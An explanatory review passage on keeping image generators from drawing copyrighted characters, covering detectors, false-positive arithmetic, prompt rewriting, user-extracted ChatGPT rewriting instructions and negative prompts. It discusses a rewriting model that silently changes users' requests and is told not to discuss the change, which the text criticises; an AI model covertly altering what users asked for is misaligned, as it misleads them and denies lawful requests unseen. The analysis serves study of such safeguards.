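Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, ran a similar test on only six characters (Spider-Man, Iron Man, the Hulk, Mario, Batman and Superman), with five human judges instead of GPT-4V. Prompts that named the character produced it almost every time. When prompts described the character instead, the rate depended heavily on the model and the character. Midjourney drew the character in 86% to 100% of cases, and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT in 35% to 83%. The open model Stable Diffusion XL ranged from 9.6% for Mario to 93.8% for Superman. Names produced the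 character more often than in CopyCat, probably because these six are among the most famous characters in the world.

Newer models still produce protected characters from prompts that do not name them. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image generators in March 2026 with 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Prompts that named the subject produced recognisable protected content about 50% of the time. Prompts that did not name it did so 27% to 28% of the time, whether they were 30-word descriptions, 60-word descriptions or lists of keywords. On average, the services refused only 7% to 8% of the prompts that did not name the subject.

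These averages are approximate. The model that judged the images was right about 68% of the time on a separate test set, and it tended to report protected content that wasn't there. But celebrities lowered the average, so the rate for characters alone could be higher than 28%. Celebrities scored lower partly because their descriptions were often generic. Daniel Craig's, "tall and lean, with a rugged edge" and a strong jaw, could fit many other actors.

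None of these studies shows how often ordinary users get a character by accident. Language models wrote the descriptions after being told to describe a particular character. One of Hoag and colleagues' keyword lists for Wonder Woman includes "golden lasso", "tiara" and "amazonian armor", and anyone who typed those words would already have her in mind. "Videogame, plumber" is a better example of an innocent prompt. *AMCR* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another, in which a man in a cartoon mouse costume at an amusement park came out looking like Mickey Mouse. These are individual examples, and no one has measured how common such prompts are in real use.

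### Why a model connects a plumber with Mario

The success of the LAION captions suggests an explanation. An image model learns from pictures and their captions, so it connects each word with the kinds of picture that appear alongside it. If many pictures of Mario have captions that mention videogames and plumbers, the model will connect those words with Mario even when his name is missing.

Two harmless words can be enough to evoke a character, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 training captions contain "plumber", and 500 of their pictures (5%) show Mario. Suppose also that 100,000 captions contain "videogame", and 3,000 of their pictures (3%) show Mario. Only 400 captions contain both words, but 380 of their pictures (95%) show Mario. A filter that checks each word separately would find little reason to block either.

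This account fits the results, but He and colleagues didn't test it directly. That would require training a model without the suspicious captions and checking whether "videogame, plumber" still produced Mario. The LAION captions may also have worked better than ordinary text simply because captions describe what things look like.

A model doesn't need many pictures to learn what something looks like. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found that three versions of Stable Diffusion began to imitate a face or art style once the training data contained about 200 to 600 pictures of it. Training a new model for every possible number of pictures would have been far too expensive, so they took sets of 400 people or styles, sorted each set by the number of pictures in the training data, and looked for the point at which the generated images began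 to resemble the real ones. They didn't test characters, and their method assumes that all faces or styles are about equally easy to learn. But if characters are even roughly like faces and styles in this respect, a model trained on billions of pictures will have learned thousands of them, including many that a company wouldn't think to put on its list.

Leaving official artwork out of the training data may not be enough either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences. The model presumably learned the characters from photographs of objects such as costumes and toys. The prompts named the characters. The paper shows only selected examples, so it is unclear how often this happens.

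### Two detectors for descriptions

He et al. tried two detectors for prompts that describe a character without naming it. They needed one because some of their safeguards work only if the company already knows which character the prompt is likely to produce.

The lookup detector uses a database of character descriptions. It embeds the user's prompt with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and finds the most similar description. If the cosine similarity is above 0.7, it flags the prompt. Methods such as Latent Guard use a similar embedding check, but they compare the prompt with a short concept, such as Mario's name, rather than with a description of him. Using descriptions should help with indirect anchors such as "a cheerful man with a thick moustache, a red cap and blue overalls", which does not contain the name "Mario" but has many words in common with other descriptions of him.

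The other detector is a language model that receives the prompt and the question "Does the following description resemble any copyrighted character?" It needs no database, because it relies on what it learned about characters in training. But the company can't easily control which characters count. The model may flag one that the company has a licence to draw, or miss a minor one that it learned little about.

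He and colleagues tested both detectors on about 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary prompts.

| Detector | Accuracy | Character descriptions flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 93.28% | 91.26% | 4.36% |
| Language model | 95.14% | 93.68% | 3.32% |

The language model did slightly better on every measure, but the test is too small to show that it is the better detector. Its advantage on ordinary prompts was about two out of 200.

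He and colleagues conclude that a good detector is fairly easy to build. That seems too optimistic, because their test was easy. They considered the ordinary prompts unlikely to cause copyright problems, so the test provides little evidence about near misses, such as a prompt for a real plumber in a red cap. The character prompts were full descriptions, which contain much more for a detector to match than a short prompt such as "videogame, plumber". The similarity between those two words and a long description could well be below 0.7.

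The detectors also estimate whether a text resembles a character, not whether the image model will draw that character. Playground produced the character from only about half of the descriptions, so a detector can correctly identify the character a prompt describes and still flag a prompt that would have produced a harmless picture.

### Why most flags could be wrong

A false positive rate of 4.36% sounds low, but most prompts on a real service have nothing to do with copyrighted characters. Suppose that 2% of prompts seek one. This figure is an assumption, since none of the studies here measured it. Out of a million prompts, 20,000 would then seek a character and 980,000 would not. The lookup detector would catch 91.26% of the 20,000, which is 18,252, and miss 1,748. It would also wrongly flag 4.36% of the 980,000, which is 42,728. The share of flags that are right is

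$$\frac{18{,}252}{18{,}252 + 42{,}728} \approx 0.30$$

So 70% of the flagged prompts would be harmless. The language model would do only a little better, with 18,736 correct flags and 32,536 wrong ones, so 63% of the prompts it flagged would be harmless.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 2%:

| Share of prompts that seek a character | Lookup: flags that are right | Language model: flags that are right |
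|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 12% |
| 2% | 30% | 37% |
| 10% | 70% | 76% |

If about 4.6% of prompts seek a copyrighted character, half of the lookup detector's flags are wrong. If only 2% do, its false positive rate would have to fall from 4.36% to about 0.2% for 90% of its flags to be right.

The false positive rate is also uncertain because the test included only about 200 ordinary prompts. The true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%, which would mean that between 19% and 48% of the lookup's flags are correct. Near misses in real traffic could raise the false positive rate.

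A company could flag only the prompts that both detectors flag. If the detectors' mistakes were independent, this would wrongly flag 1,419 of the 980,000 harmless prompts and catch 17,098 of the 20,000 others, so 92% of flags would be right. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because a prompt about a cheerful workman in a red cap and overalls could easily fool both. Combining them should still help somewhat, and the company would only have to run the slower language model on prompts that the lookup has already flagged.

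These numbers are a reason to rewrite flagged prompts rather than refuse them, because a mistaken flag then does the user much less harm. Refusing would leave 42,728 people with harmless requests without a picture, while rewriting would still give them one, perhaps with a green cap instead of a red one.

Rewriting also lets more characters through than refusing does. When He and colleagues rewrote prompts that named a character, 14 of the 50 characters were still recognisable. If the same share applied to the 18,252 correctly flagged prompts, about 5,100 pictures would still show a character. Refusing every flagged prompt would prevent those pictures, but it would also block about eight harmless requests for each one. A company that worries a lot about lawsuits might accept that, but most users would probably find it annoying.

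An image generator could also treat names and descriptions differently. A user who types "SpongeBob SquarePants" almost certainly wants SpongeBob, so refusing the prompt would rarely be a mistake. When a prompt only resembles a description of a character, the user's intent is much less certain, and rewriting the prompt makes more sense.

### Checking the parts of a prompt

To keep a long prompt from drowning out the words about a character, Yin and colleagues split it up. A language model sorts it into categories such as subject, scene, action, clothing and style. For "A plumber wearing blue overalls and a red cap fixing a sink", the subject is "plumber" and the clothing is "blue overalls" and "red cap". Each phrase $s$ then gets a risk score

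$$S(s) = \max_{r \in R} \cos\left(f(s), f(r)\right)$$

where $f$ is the CLIP text encoder and $R$ is a list of protected names, trademarks and typical visual features. The riskiest phrase in a category determines the score of that category.

Scoring each phrase separately should prevent a long scene description from hiding the red cap. But it ignores the combination of features that identifies Mario, so a baseball player's red cap gets the same score as Mario's. The lookup detector handles this better because it compares the whole prompt with the whole description.

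Yin and colleagues use the scores to decide which phrases to replace first. The ranking is relative, so even a harmless prompt has a riskiest part. They show a few examples, including this plumber, but give no figures for how often the prompt check is right.

*Semantic Prompt Analysis and Intent-Preserving Reconstruction for Generative AI Content Systems* (2026), an anonymous description on the website Technical Disclosure Commons, proposes a related system with a registry of protected characters that includes what each one looks like. The system would first look for phrases in the prompt that refer to a protected character, trademark or celebrity, then compare the embeddings of those phrases with the registry. The description includes no test results. The system also seems to depend on finding a suspicious phrase first, and the prompt "videogame, plumber" may not contain one.

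### Telling a forbidden character from a permitted one

Training the detector on near misses can reduce false alarms. *InGuard*, from Alibaba, does this for its five forbidden characters, which include Doraemon and SpongeBob.

The prompts began as a model's descriptions, in English and Chinese, of real pictures from the internet. Few of the pictures showed copyrighted characters, so a language model added characters to some of the ordinary prompts. Some of the new prompts name one or more of the five forbidden characters. Others mention different characters from the same franchise, such as Patrick Star, or unrelated characters, such as Luffy, and the detector should let these prompts through. A final group describes lookalikes.

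The detector averages the token embeddings of the prompt and passes the result to a small neural network, which also checks for nudity and gore. For characters, the network chooses one of eight labels: one for each of the five forbidden characters, one for other figures from the same franchises, one for other copyrighted characters and one for everything else. The system acts only on the five labels for forbidden characters, and it changes the embeddings instead of refusing the prompt.

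The separate labels probably help. If the network only had to choose between "forbidden" and "harmless", it could do fairly well by flagging anything that mentions Bikini Bottom, the town where SpongeBob lives. With a separate label for Patrick Star, it has to learn to tell which of the town's residents the prompt is about.

The network caught between 99.3% and 99.9% of risky prompts about the five characters, depending on the image model. One ordinary text classifier caught about 98.5% to 98.9% of them, and another caught about 96.5% to 97.2%. Across all three kinds of risk, the network wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0% and 13.1% for the text classifiers.

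The paper doesn't give a separate false alarm rate for characters, but an upper limit can be calculated from its other figures. The network chose the right character label for at least 98.15% of the 10,000 test prompts, so it made at most 185 mistakes. Even if every mistake had been a false alarm, the network would have wrongly flagged only 2.5% of the 7,501 prompts that weren't about a forbidden character. The rate could be much higher for prompts about lookalikes and characters such as Patrick Star. If the test contained only a few hundred of these prompts, they could account for most of the mistakes.

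The forbidden prompts in the test name their characters, so the high detection rate doesn't show that the network recognises unnamed ones. Descriptions without a name are mostly in the lookalike group, which the network learns to let through. One is "round blue robot animal without ears", which describes Doraemon fairly accurately. He et al. would call it a possible indirect anchor. InGuard leaves such cases to a later check for forbidden characters in the half-finished picture.

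That check would rarely have mattered in this test. Without any safeguards, only 0.03% to 0.07% of the 7,501 permitted prompts produced one of the five characters, which is at most about five pictures per model. The rate in CopyCat was far higher, at 48%, but most of the prompts in this test were unrelated to the five characters. The model that judged the images was also told to count only near-perfect likenesses and to reject a figure with the wrong hairstyle. Even when the prompt named Elsa, it recognised her in only 22% to 67% of the pictures. The result is weak evidence that newer models have stopped drawing unnamed characters, especially since Hoag and colleagues still found many of them in March 2026.

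The network can also assign only one character label to each prompt. If a prompt describes Elsa and SpongeBob riding a bicycle together, the system removes only one of them from the embeddings. Adding a sixth character means writing new prompts and retraining the network, whereas the lookup detector needs only one more description in its database.

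## Rewriting the prompt to describe a different character

When a service flags a prompt, it can ask a language model to write a new one that describes a different character. A user who typed "Mario" then gets a different plumber. The rewriter should keep the general kind of character the user wanted, such as a plumber or a cartoon mouse, and change the colours, hair, clothing and any emblem that make the original recognisable. Deleting the name is not enough, because a language model that has to describe a plumber after reading "Mario" will readily produce a red cap and a moustache.

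### The instruction

Many services rewrite prompts to get better pictures. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a paper on an image generator that uses such a rewriter, argues that a good rewriter should leave a clear prompt essentially unchanged. A copyright rewriter can't follow that rule, because it has to change even a clear prompt like "Mario riding a bicycle".

DALL·E 3, the image model OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2023, combined the two jobs. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT added detail to vague requests, removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. The card's examples for public figures mostly replace a name with a role. "Lebron James as a jockey" became "a professional basketball player as a jockey", and Kim Jong-un became "a political leader". Another prompt asked for Nelson Mandela in the suit of Marvel's superhero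 Black Panther. The rewrite replaced Mandela with an elderly politician but kept the Black Panther suit.

He and colleagues reconstructed the instruction behind these rewrites from versions that users had extracted from ChatGPT. Their version may differ from OpenAI's text because the extraction may be inexact. They also edited it to stress copyright and limit the length of the new prompt. They checked by hand that ChatGPT passed their rewrites on to DALL·E 3 without rewording them.

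In their version, the language model must not name, mention or describe copyrighted characters, even indirectly. It should instead describe a specific, different character in detail, with a different colour, hairstyle or other defining visual feature. The new prompt should be about 60 words long, and the model shouldn't discuss copyright policy with the user. If a prompt names an artist whose latest work dates from after 1912, the model replaces the name with three adjectives for the style, an art movement and the artist's main medium. If a prompt includes people, the model states each person's descent and gender.

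Because the instruction uses the word "or", a rewriter could satisfy it by changing a single feature, such as making Mario's overalls purple, and the prompt would still describe Mario.

### What the rewriter did with "Mario"

He and colleagues quote the beginning of GPT-4's rewrite of the one-word prompt "Mario". It changes even less than the instruction requires.

| Phrase in the rewrite | What it does |
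|---|---|
| "inspired by the world of classic video games" | Keeps the setting that Mario comes from |
| "middle-aged man of Italian descent" | Keeps his age and origin |
| "robust physique" | Keeps his build |
| "red shirt and blue overalls" | Keeps both garments and both colours |
| "bushy mustache and a red cap" | Keeps his face and headgear |

The rewrite removes only the name. The rule about stating each person's descent may even have strengthened the resemblance by adding that he is Italian. The rewrite also calls the moustache and cap his "most distinctive features" and describes what he "typically" wears, as if describing a character who already exists. Yet the quoted part leaves out that he is a plumber, the trait the rewriter should have kept.

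A better rewrite might be:

> A cheerful, tall and lanky cartoon plumber with a long grey ponytail, round glasses and a clean-shaven face stands in a sunny bathroom, with copper pipes winding across the wall behind him. He wears a mustard-yellow raincoat and purple rubber boots, and carries a large wrench over one shoulder.

This keeps the cheerful plumber but changes his build, hair, face, clothes and colours. It also removes the cap, and with it the red "M". The changes have to be made together, because changing only the cap and shirt from red to green would produce something close to Luigi, Mario's brother, who also belongs to Nintendo.

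The rewrite also leaves out "video game", because "videogame, plumber" was enough to produce Mario. It uses "clean-shaven" rather than "no moustache", since an image model may draw a moustache simply because the prompt mentions one. "Cartoon" and "plumber" together might still produce Mario in some models, so a company would have to test prompts like this one.

If the user asks for Mario riding a bicycle, the rewrite should keep the bicycle. Splitting the prompt into parts, as Yin and colleagues do, makes this easier because the rewriter can replace the risky name and leave the bicycle alone. The method helps less when the whole prompt is "Mario", since the rewriter still has to invent everything else.

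### How much rewriting helps

He et al. had GPT-4 rewrite the names of their 50 characters and gave the rewrites to Playground v2.5. They ran the test three times and reported the averages.

| Prompt | DETECT (characters recognised, out of 50) | CONS (match with the general request) |
|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.33 | 0.75 |
| Rewritten prompt | 14.33 | 0.80 |

Rewriting therefore prevented just over half of the recognisable characters, and the pictures matched the general request slightly better than before.

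Part of that improvement comes from removing the name. Playground still drew 21 of the 50 characters from descriptions of about the same length that left out the name without changing the character. So removing the name accounts for about nine of the 16 characters that rewriting prevented, and trying to describe someone different accounts for about seven. These figures are rough because the results varied by two or three characters between runs, but they suggest that GPT-4 often still described the original character, as it did with Mario.

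He and colleagues think CONS rose because the rewritten prompts contain more detail. This seems plausible, especially for the 20 or so characters that Playground didn't draw recognisably from their names. A model that can't draw a character from its name can still draw a cartoon mouse if the prompt describes one. The rise doesn't mean that users would be happier, though, since someone who typed "Mickey Mouse" may not want a different mouse.

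### Why rewrites fail

Rewritten prompts that still produce the character tend to contain more of the words that image models associate with it. He and colleagues took the five keywords that appear most often with each character's name in the LAION captions and counted how many each rewritten prompt contained. Prompts that still produced the character contained 0.667 of these keywords on average, compared with 0.387 for those that didn't.

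These keywords can't explain every failure. If the failed rewrites contained an average of 0.667 keywords, at least a third contained none. The image model must have generated those characters from other words, or from the description as a whole.

He et al. generated 100 rewrites for each character and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to the embedding of the character's name. Image generators produced 20 of the 50 characters from the closest rewrites and 12 from the most distant.

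A company could use this by generating many rewrites and sending the image model the most distant one. The gain would probably be small, because in the main test the most distant of 100 rewrites produced only about two fewer characters than the average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A very distant rewrite might also no longer describe a plumber.

The length of the new prompt may be part of the problem. A rewriter that starts from a single name has to fill about 60 words, and every extra detail could be one of the character's features. A shorter rewrite, such as "a cartoon plumber in a yellow raincoat", would contain fewer clues, but it would also leave more of the picture to the image model, which might fill the gaps with Mario.

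Checking the rewrite before using it seems more promising. The rewritten "Mario" prompt reads like a description of Mario, so a detector that compares prompts with character descriptions would probably flag it. The service could then ask for another rewrite.

OpenAI tested something similar in 2023 for its rules on describing people. With improved instructions, ChatGPT's rewrites scored 64.0 for following those rules. The score rose to 75.3 when GPT-4 revised the rewrites a second time, and to 77.1 with a specially trained GPT-3.5. The scores don't cover copyright, and OpenAI states that they are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI still launched DALL·E 3 without the second revision, after weighing performance against delay and the effect on users.

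### Adding instructions for the image model

Another approach is to tell the image model itself to be original. In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, from December 2025, three researchers at the reinsurance company Munich Re tested two such instructions on He and colleagues' 50 characters.

Both additions borrow from techniques for language models. The first uses chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a problem in steps. Here the steps are to imagine a new interpretation of the character, add a creative twist, and then make sure the image is legally distinct from the copyrighted character. The second, a task instruction, asks for an entirely original creation with "inventive shapes, different colors, and fantastical clothing".

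The image models probably didn't follow any steps. The three models in the study, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt, turn the whole text into embeddings and generate the image from those. They don't reason about a draft and check it against copyright law. If the additions work, it is probably because words like "fantastical clothing" make the picture look less like the character's usual design.

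The researchers combined these additions with rewriting and with a negative prompt containing the character's name. Their rewriting was simpler than He and colleagues'. It replaced the name with up to ten keywords, which for Mario included "red hat, mustache, blue overalls and white gloves", and did not try to describe a different character. Human judges who knew the characters then decided whether each picture infringed copyright. The table shows the share of characters for which they said it did.

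| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Name + steps | 38% | 80% | 62% |
| Name + task instruction | 6% | 72% | 60% |
| Keywords | 12% | 38% | 32% |
| Keywords + steps | 4% | 28% | 26% |
| Keywords + task instruction | 4% | 36% | 28% |
| Name, with negative prompt | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Name + steps, with negative prompt | 0% | 12% | 32% |
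| Name + task instruction, with negative prompt | 0% | 8% | 18% |
| Keywords, with negative prompt | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Keywords + steps, with negative prompt | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Keywords + task instruction, with negative prompt | 0% | 4% | 4% |

With 50 characters, each one accounts for two percentage points, so many of the differences are only a few pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3, for example, adding the steps to the keywords reduced the number of infringing characters from 19 to 14. The paper's text contradicts its table by stating that neither addition helped in this case.

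On Stable Diffusion 2, the task instruction cut the rate from 68% to 6%, even though the prompt still named the character. On the two other models, the same instruction helped with only three characters each. The Munich Re researchers suggest that larger models may have memorised the characters more thoroughly. Another possible reason is that the researchers chose the wording by comparing several versions on Stable Diffusion 2, partly by infringement rate. An instruction chosen because it works on one model will tend to look better on that model than on others.

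The additions were more useful alongside a negative prompt. On PixArt, the task instruction reduced the rate from 44% to 18% when the prompt contained the name, and from 10% to 4% when it contained keywords. The rate fell to between 0% and 6% on all three models when the researchers combined keywords, a negative prompt and either addition.

To check whether the pictures still matched the request, they measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each picture and the character's keywords. The two additions usually lowered this score by 5% or less, and by about 10% at most. Negative prompts lowered it more, and on Stable Diffusion 3 some of them left only an empty background.

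This score is seriously flawed for judging rewrites because it gives a picture credit for a red hat and blue overalls, which are among Mario's keywords. A lanky plumber in a yellow raincoat would lose points for the changes that made him a different character. CONS is fairer here because it measures only whether the picture shows the general type of character.

The individual pictures also show that the right change depends on the character. Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, became a generic snowman, and Buzz Lightyear became an ordinary astronaut with wings. Pikachu remained recognisable in new clothes and partly different colours, presumably because his shape matters more than what he wears. Groot, Marvel's walking tree, stayed recognisable under every method in the PixArt examples. A rewriter that always changes the hair and clothes will therefore do little to disguise Pikachu. It should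 probably first identify what makes the character recognisable, which a language model can do much better than an image model. The Munich Re study didn't try giving its instructions to the rewriter instead.

### Whether to rewrite without telling the user

DALL·E 3's rewriting was mostly invisible to users. The technology news site The Decoder called it "essentially a stealth moderation system" in *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*. The site also published an extracted instruction that tells ChatGPT to "silently modify" prompts that refer to real people. The version given by He and colleagues similarly forbids any discussion of copyright policy, so a user who typed "Mario" would get another character with no explanation.

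This overrides users who have a right to what they asked for. A toy company with a licence to draw Mario would get the same substitute as everyone else, because the rewriter receives only the prompt. Another user might want Mickey Mouse as he looked in the 1928 cartoon *Steamboat Willie*. That version is out of copyright in the United States, though the modern one with white gloves is not, as He and colleagues explain. If the rewriter turned every Mickey into another mouse, this user would be denied a lawful request without being told.

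Fairy-tale characters are even harder to rewrite. The list in He et al. includes Cinderella and Snow White, who are much older than Disney's films. For a user who wants the fairy tale, the best rewrite would keep Cinderella and change only Disney's design. But her name alone may make the image model draw the Disney version.

Rewriting can also spoil requests that had nothing to do with copyright. OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning or go against the user's preferences. In one of its examples, the rewriter added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene with tiny potato kings, because it was meant to make people in the pictures more diverse.

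*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence that rewriting prompts has a drawback. Its 1,893 participants were asked to reproduce a target picture as closely as they could in at least ten attempts. They used DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual GPT-4 rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with most of the rewriting suppressed. None knew that the system might change their prompts.

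DALL·E 3's pictures were closer to the target than DALL·E 2's by 0.0164 in cosine similarity without most of the rewriting, but by only 0.0069 with it. Rewriting therefore erased 58% of the gain from the newer model (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the meaning.

The experiment was run in December 2023, and newer language models may well rewrite prompts more faithfully. Copying a picture is also a harsh test, because every unwanted detail counts against the result, and even the full gain from DALL·E 3 was only about 0.19 standard deviations. Still, the rewriting in this experiment was meant to improve the pictures. A copyright rewriter deliberately changes what the user asked for, so it should be even more frustrating for people with an exact picture in mind.

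The main argument for rewriting a prompt is that refusing it serves users worse. He et al. assume that someone who asked for Mickey Mouse may still be satisfied with another cartoon mouse.

The argument is convincing for people whose prompts the service flagged by mistake, but less so for a parent who wants Mario on a birthday card. After a clear refusal, the parent would know to look elsewhere, while silent rewriting might lead them to try ten more prompts. None of these studies surveyed such users about which they would prefer.

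Much of the objection, however, is that the rewriting is silent, and a service could do it openly by showing the new prompt with a short note, such as "I can't draw Mario, so I've described a different plumber." OpenAI already does part of this. According to its developer documentation, the language model automatically revises image prompts to improve performance, and developers can read the result in a field called "revised_prompt". People who use the developers' apps will see the new wording only if the developers choose to display it.

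Users seem to like this kind of openness. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) studied a system that turns a user's wishes into a list of visual requirements. Participants commented favourably on seeing the list, and one praised being able to edit it before the system made the picture. But the system was helping them get what they wanted, and people may be less pleased to see a list of what they can't have.

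Openness would also help outsiders judge how well rewriting works. Hoag and colleagues found that services refused prompts with names more often than prompts without them, and took this as a sign that companies use both blocklists and rewriting. The refusals are decent evidence for blocklists but provide little evidence about rewriting, because a service that rewrites a prompt returns a picture instead of an error.

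A user who sees the new prompt may edit the red cap back in, so the service would have to check the edited version before drawing it. But hiding the rewrite offers little protection against determined users, who can describe Mario in their own words from the start. For companies with a licence, the service could record which characters each account may draw and skip the rewriting for those. Someone who wants the 1928 Mickey Mouse would still need a rewriter that can tell that version from later ones.

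## Steering the image model away from a character as it draws

A rewritten prompt can still produce the character, as it did for 14 of the 50 characters in the CopyCat tests. But a diffusion model draws in many small steps, and a company that runs its own model can steer each step away from the character. It usually does this with a negative prompt, a second text that lists what the picture should not contain. Newer methods choose the most ordinary of several pictures, blend two prompts, or swap the character's embedding for that of a generic stand-in.

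### Guidance and the negative prompt

The unwanted content needs a separate text prompt because image models handle the word "not" badly. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) gives the example of "a scientist who is not wearing glasses". This prompt often produces a scientist with glasses, sometimes more often than "a scientist" does.

Negative prompts build on classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) developed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* to make pictures better, though somewhat less varied. In training, they hid the labels of some pictures at random, so that one network learned to predict the noise both with and without a label. At each step of drawing, the network makes both predictions, and the program exaggerates the difference between them.

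Users later found that they could replace the missing text with a description of what they didn't want. The program then calculates

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ is the predicted noise for the wanted text, $\epsilon_{\text{neg}}$ is the predicted noise for the unwanted text, and $s$ is the guidance scale. It starts at the unwanted prediction, moves towards the wanted one and, if $s$ is above 1, goes past it. At $s = 1$ the unwanted text cancels out and has no effect.

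Suppose the half-finished picture consists of just two numbers, (1.0, 1.0). The prompt is "a cartoon plumber", the negative prompt is "Mario", and $s$ is 3. Let the predicted noise be (0.5, 0.2) for the plumber and (0.4, 0.6) for Mario. Then

$$\hat\epsilon = (0.4,\ 0.6) + 3\,(0.1,\ -0.4) = (0.7,\ -0.6)$$

If the model removes a tenth of this noise, the picture becomes (0.93, 1.06). The plumber prediction alone would have given (0.95, 0.98), and the Mario prediction (0.96, 0.94). The two predictions differ mainly in the second number. The Mario prediction would have lowered it more, so guidance raises it instead. In the next step, the model makes two new predictions from the new picture.

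A negative prompt adds almost no computation to a model that already uses guidance, because it only replaces the empty text in a prediction the model makes anyway.

If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the two predictions are identical, so their difference is zero and the formula gives the ordinary prediction for "Mario". The negative prompt removes the exaggeration that guidance normally adds, but it doesn't push the picture away from him.

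### Negative prompts in the CopyCat tests

He and colleagues tested negative prompts on Playground v2.5, with 50 steps and a guidance scale of 3. They tried the words "Copyrighted character", the character's name, and keywords associated with the character. The keywords were the five with embeddings closest to the name, the five that appear most often with the name in LAION captions, or both. The table shows the number of characters recognised out of 50 (DETECT), with CONS in brackets.

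| Negative prompt | Prompt: character's name | Prompt: rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.33 (0.75) | 14.33 (0.80) |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.33 (0.74) | 17.33 (0.80) |
| "Copyrighted character" + 10 keywords | 23.33 (0.72) | 7.00 (0.81) |
| Name | 23.67 (0.76) | 7.67 (0.81) |
| Name + 5 LAION keywords | 20.67 (0.75) | 5.00 (0.81) |
| Name + 10 keywords | 20.67 (0.72) | 4.33 (0.81) |

When the prompt was the character's name, even the longest negative prompt still left 20.67 characters. He and colleagues take this as a sign that image models are deeply anchored to the names. The formula suggests a simpler reason. When the name is both the prompt and the negative prompt, the two cancel, so the 23.67 in the fourth row may just be what Playground draws without guidance. Adding keywords to the negative prompt makes the two differ, but they still share the name.

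Rewriting removes the character's name from the prompt, which helps the negative prompt work. Together, they reduced the count from 30.33 to 4.33, and the pictures still showed the general type of character. The last two rows are too close to show that ten keywords work better than five.

The phrase "copyrighted character" had no useful effect on its own, presumably because captions rarely mention copyright. The service therefore has to know which character to name. He and colleagues assumed that it does, and their tests of the two detectors were meant to show that this assumption is realistic. The lookup detector can supply the name because the description it matches belongs to a particular character.

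They also tried the name as a negative prompt when the user describes a character without naming it. With 60-word descriptions, the number of characters that got through fell from 21.00 to 10.33, and CONS stayed at 0.78. With five LAION keywords as the prompt, the count fell from 19.67 to 12.33, and with 20 keywords it fell from 28.00 to 20.67. These figures assume a perfect detector. The lookup detector missed 8.74% of descriptions in its own test. If it missed the same share of the 60-word descriptions, and the missed ones were typical, about 11.3 characters would get through instead of 10.33.

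The full combination of rewriting, name and ten keywords worked on three other image models too, but less well on a video model:

| Model | DETECT before | DETECT after | CONS before | CONS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.00 | 1.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| PixArt-α | 24.67 | 4.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.67 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| VideoFusion (video) | 28.33 | 11.33 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

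He and colleagues don't explain why 11.33 characters remained in the videos. They took three frames from each video, which may have given the judge more chances to recognise the character.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

A service that put every forbidden name in the negative prompt of every picture would not need a detector, but a long list would not fit into CLIP's 77 tokens. There is also some evidence that negative prompts can do harm when the unwanted thing would not have appeared anyway.

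Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked which parts of the picture the words in a negative prompt affect at each step of 30-step runs of Stable Diffusion 2. In one example, "glasses" in an ordinary prompt affected a woman's face within the first four steps, while "glasses" in a negative prompt didn't affect it until the eighth. The model makes its two predictions separately, and they interact only through the subtraction, so the negative text has nothing to cancel until the unwanted object starts to appear. Over ten pairs of prompts, nouns in the negative prompt had their strongest effect around step 5, and adjectives took full effect around step 10.

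A negative prompt does not remove an object if it takes effect too late. Ban and colleagues show a potted plant that remained because the negative prompt began to affect its corner of the picture only at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete.

Using a negative prompt only at the start can backfire. When Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that would not otherwise have had any. They argue that subtracting an object's outline from a plain background leaves a visible trace, which the model then develops into the object. They recommend starting the negative prompt a few steps into the drawing.

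They studied everyday objects, so it is unclear how far this applies to characters. He and colleagues used their negative prompts throughout generation, so later steps could remove any such trace. Still, a company would be wise to test "Mario" as a negative prompt on some pictures of ordinary plumbers before using it on all of them.

### Whether fast models accept negative prompts

Many image models now come in a fast version that draws in one to eight steps instead of 20 to 50. Developers make these versions by distillation, which means training a model to produce in a few steps what a slower one produces in many. Most of them, including FLUX.1 schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, run without guidance, so an ordinary negative prompt has no effect.

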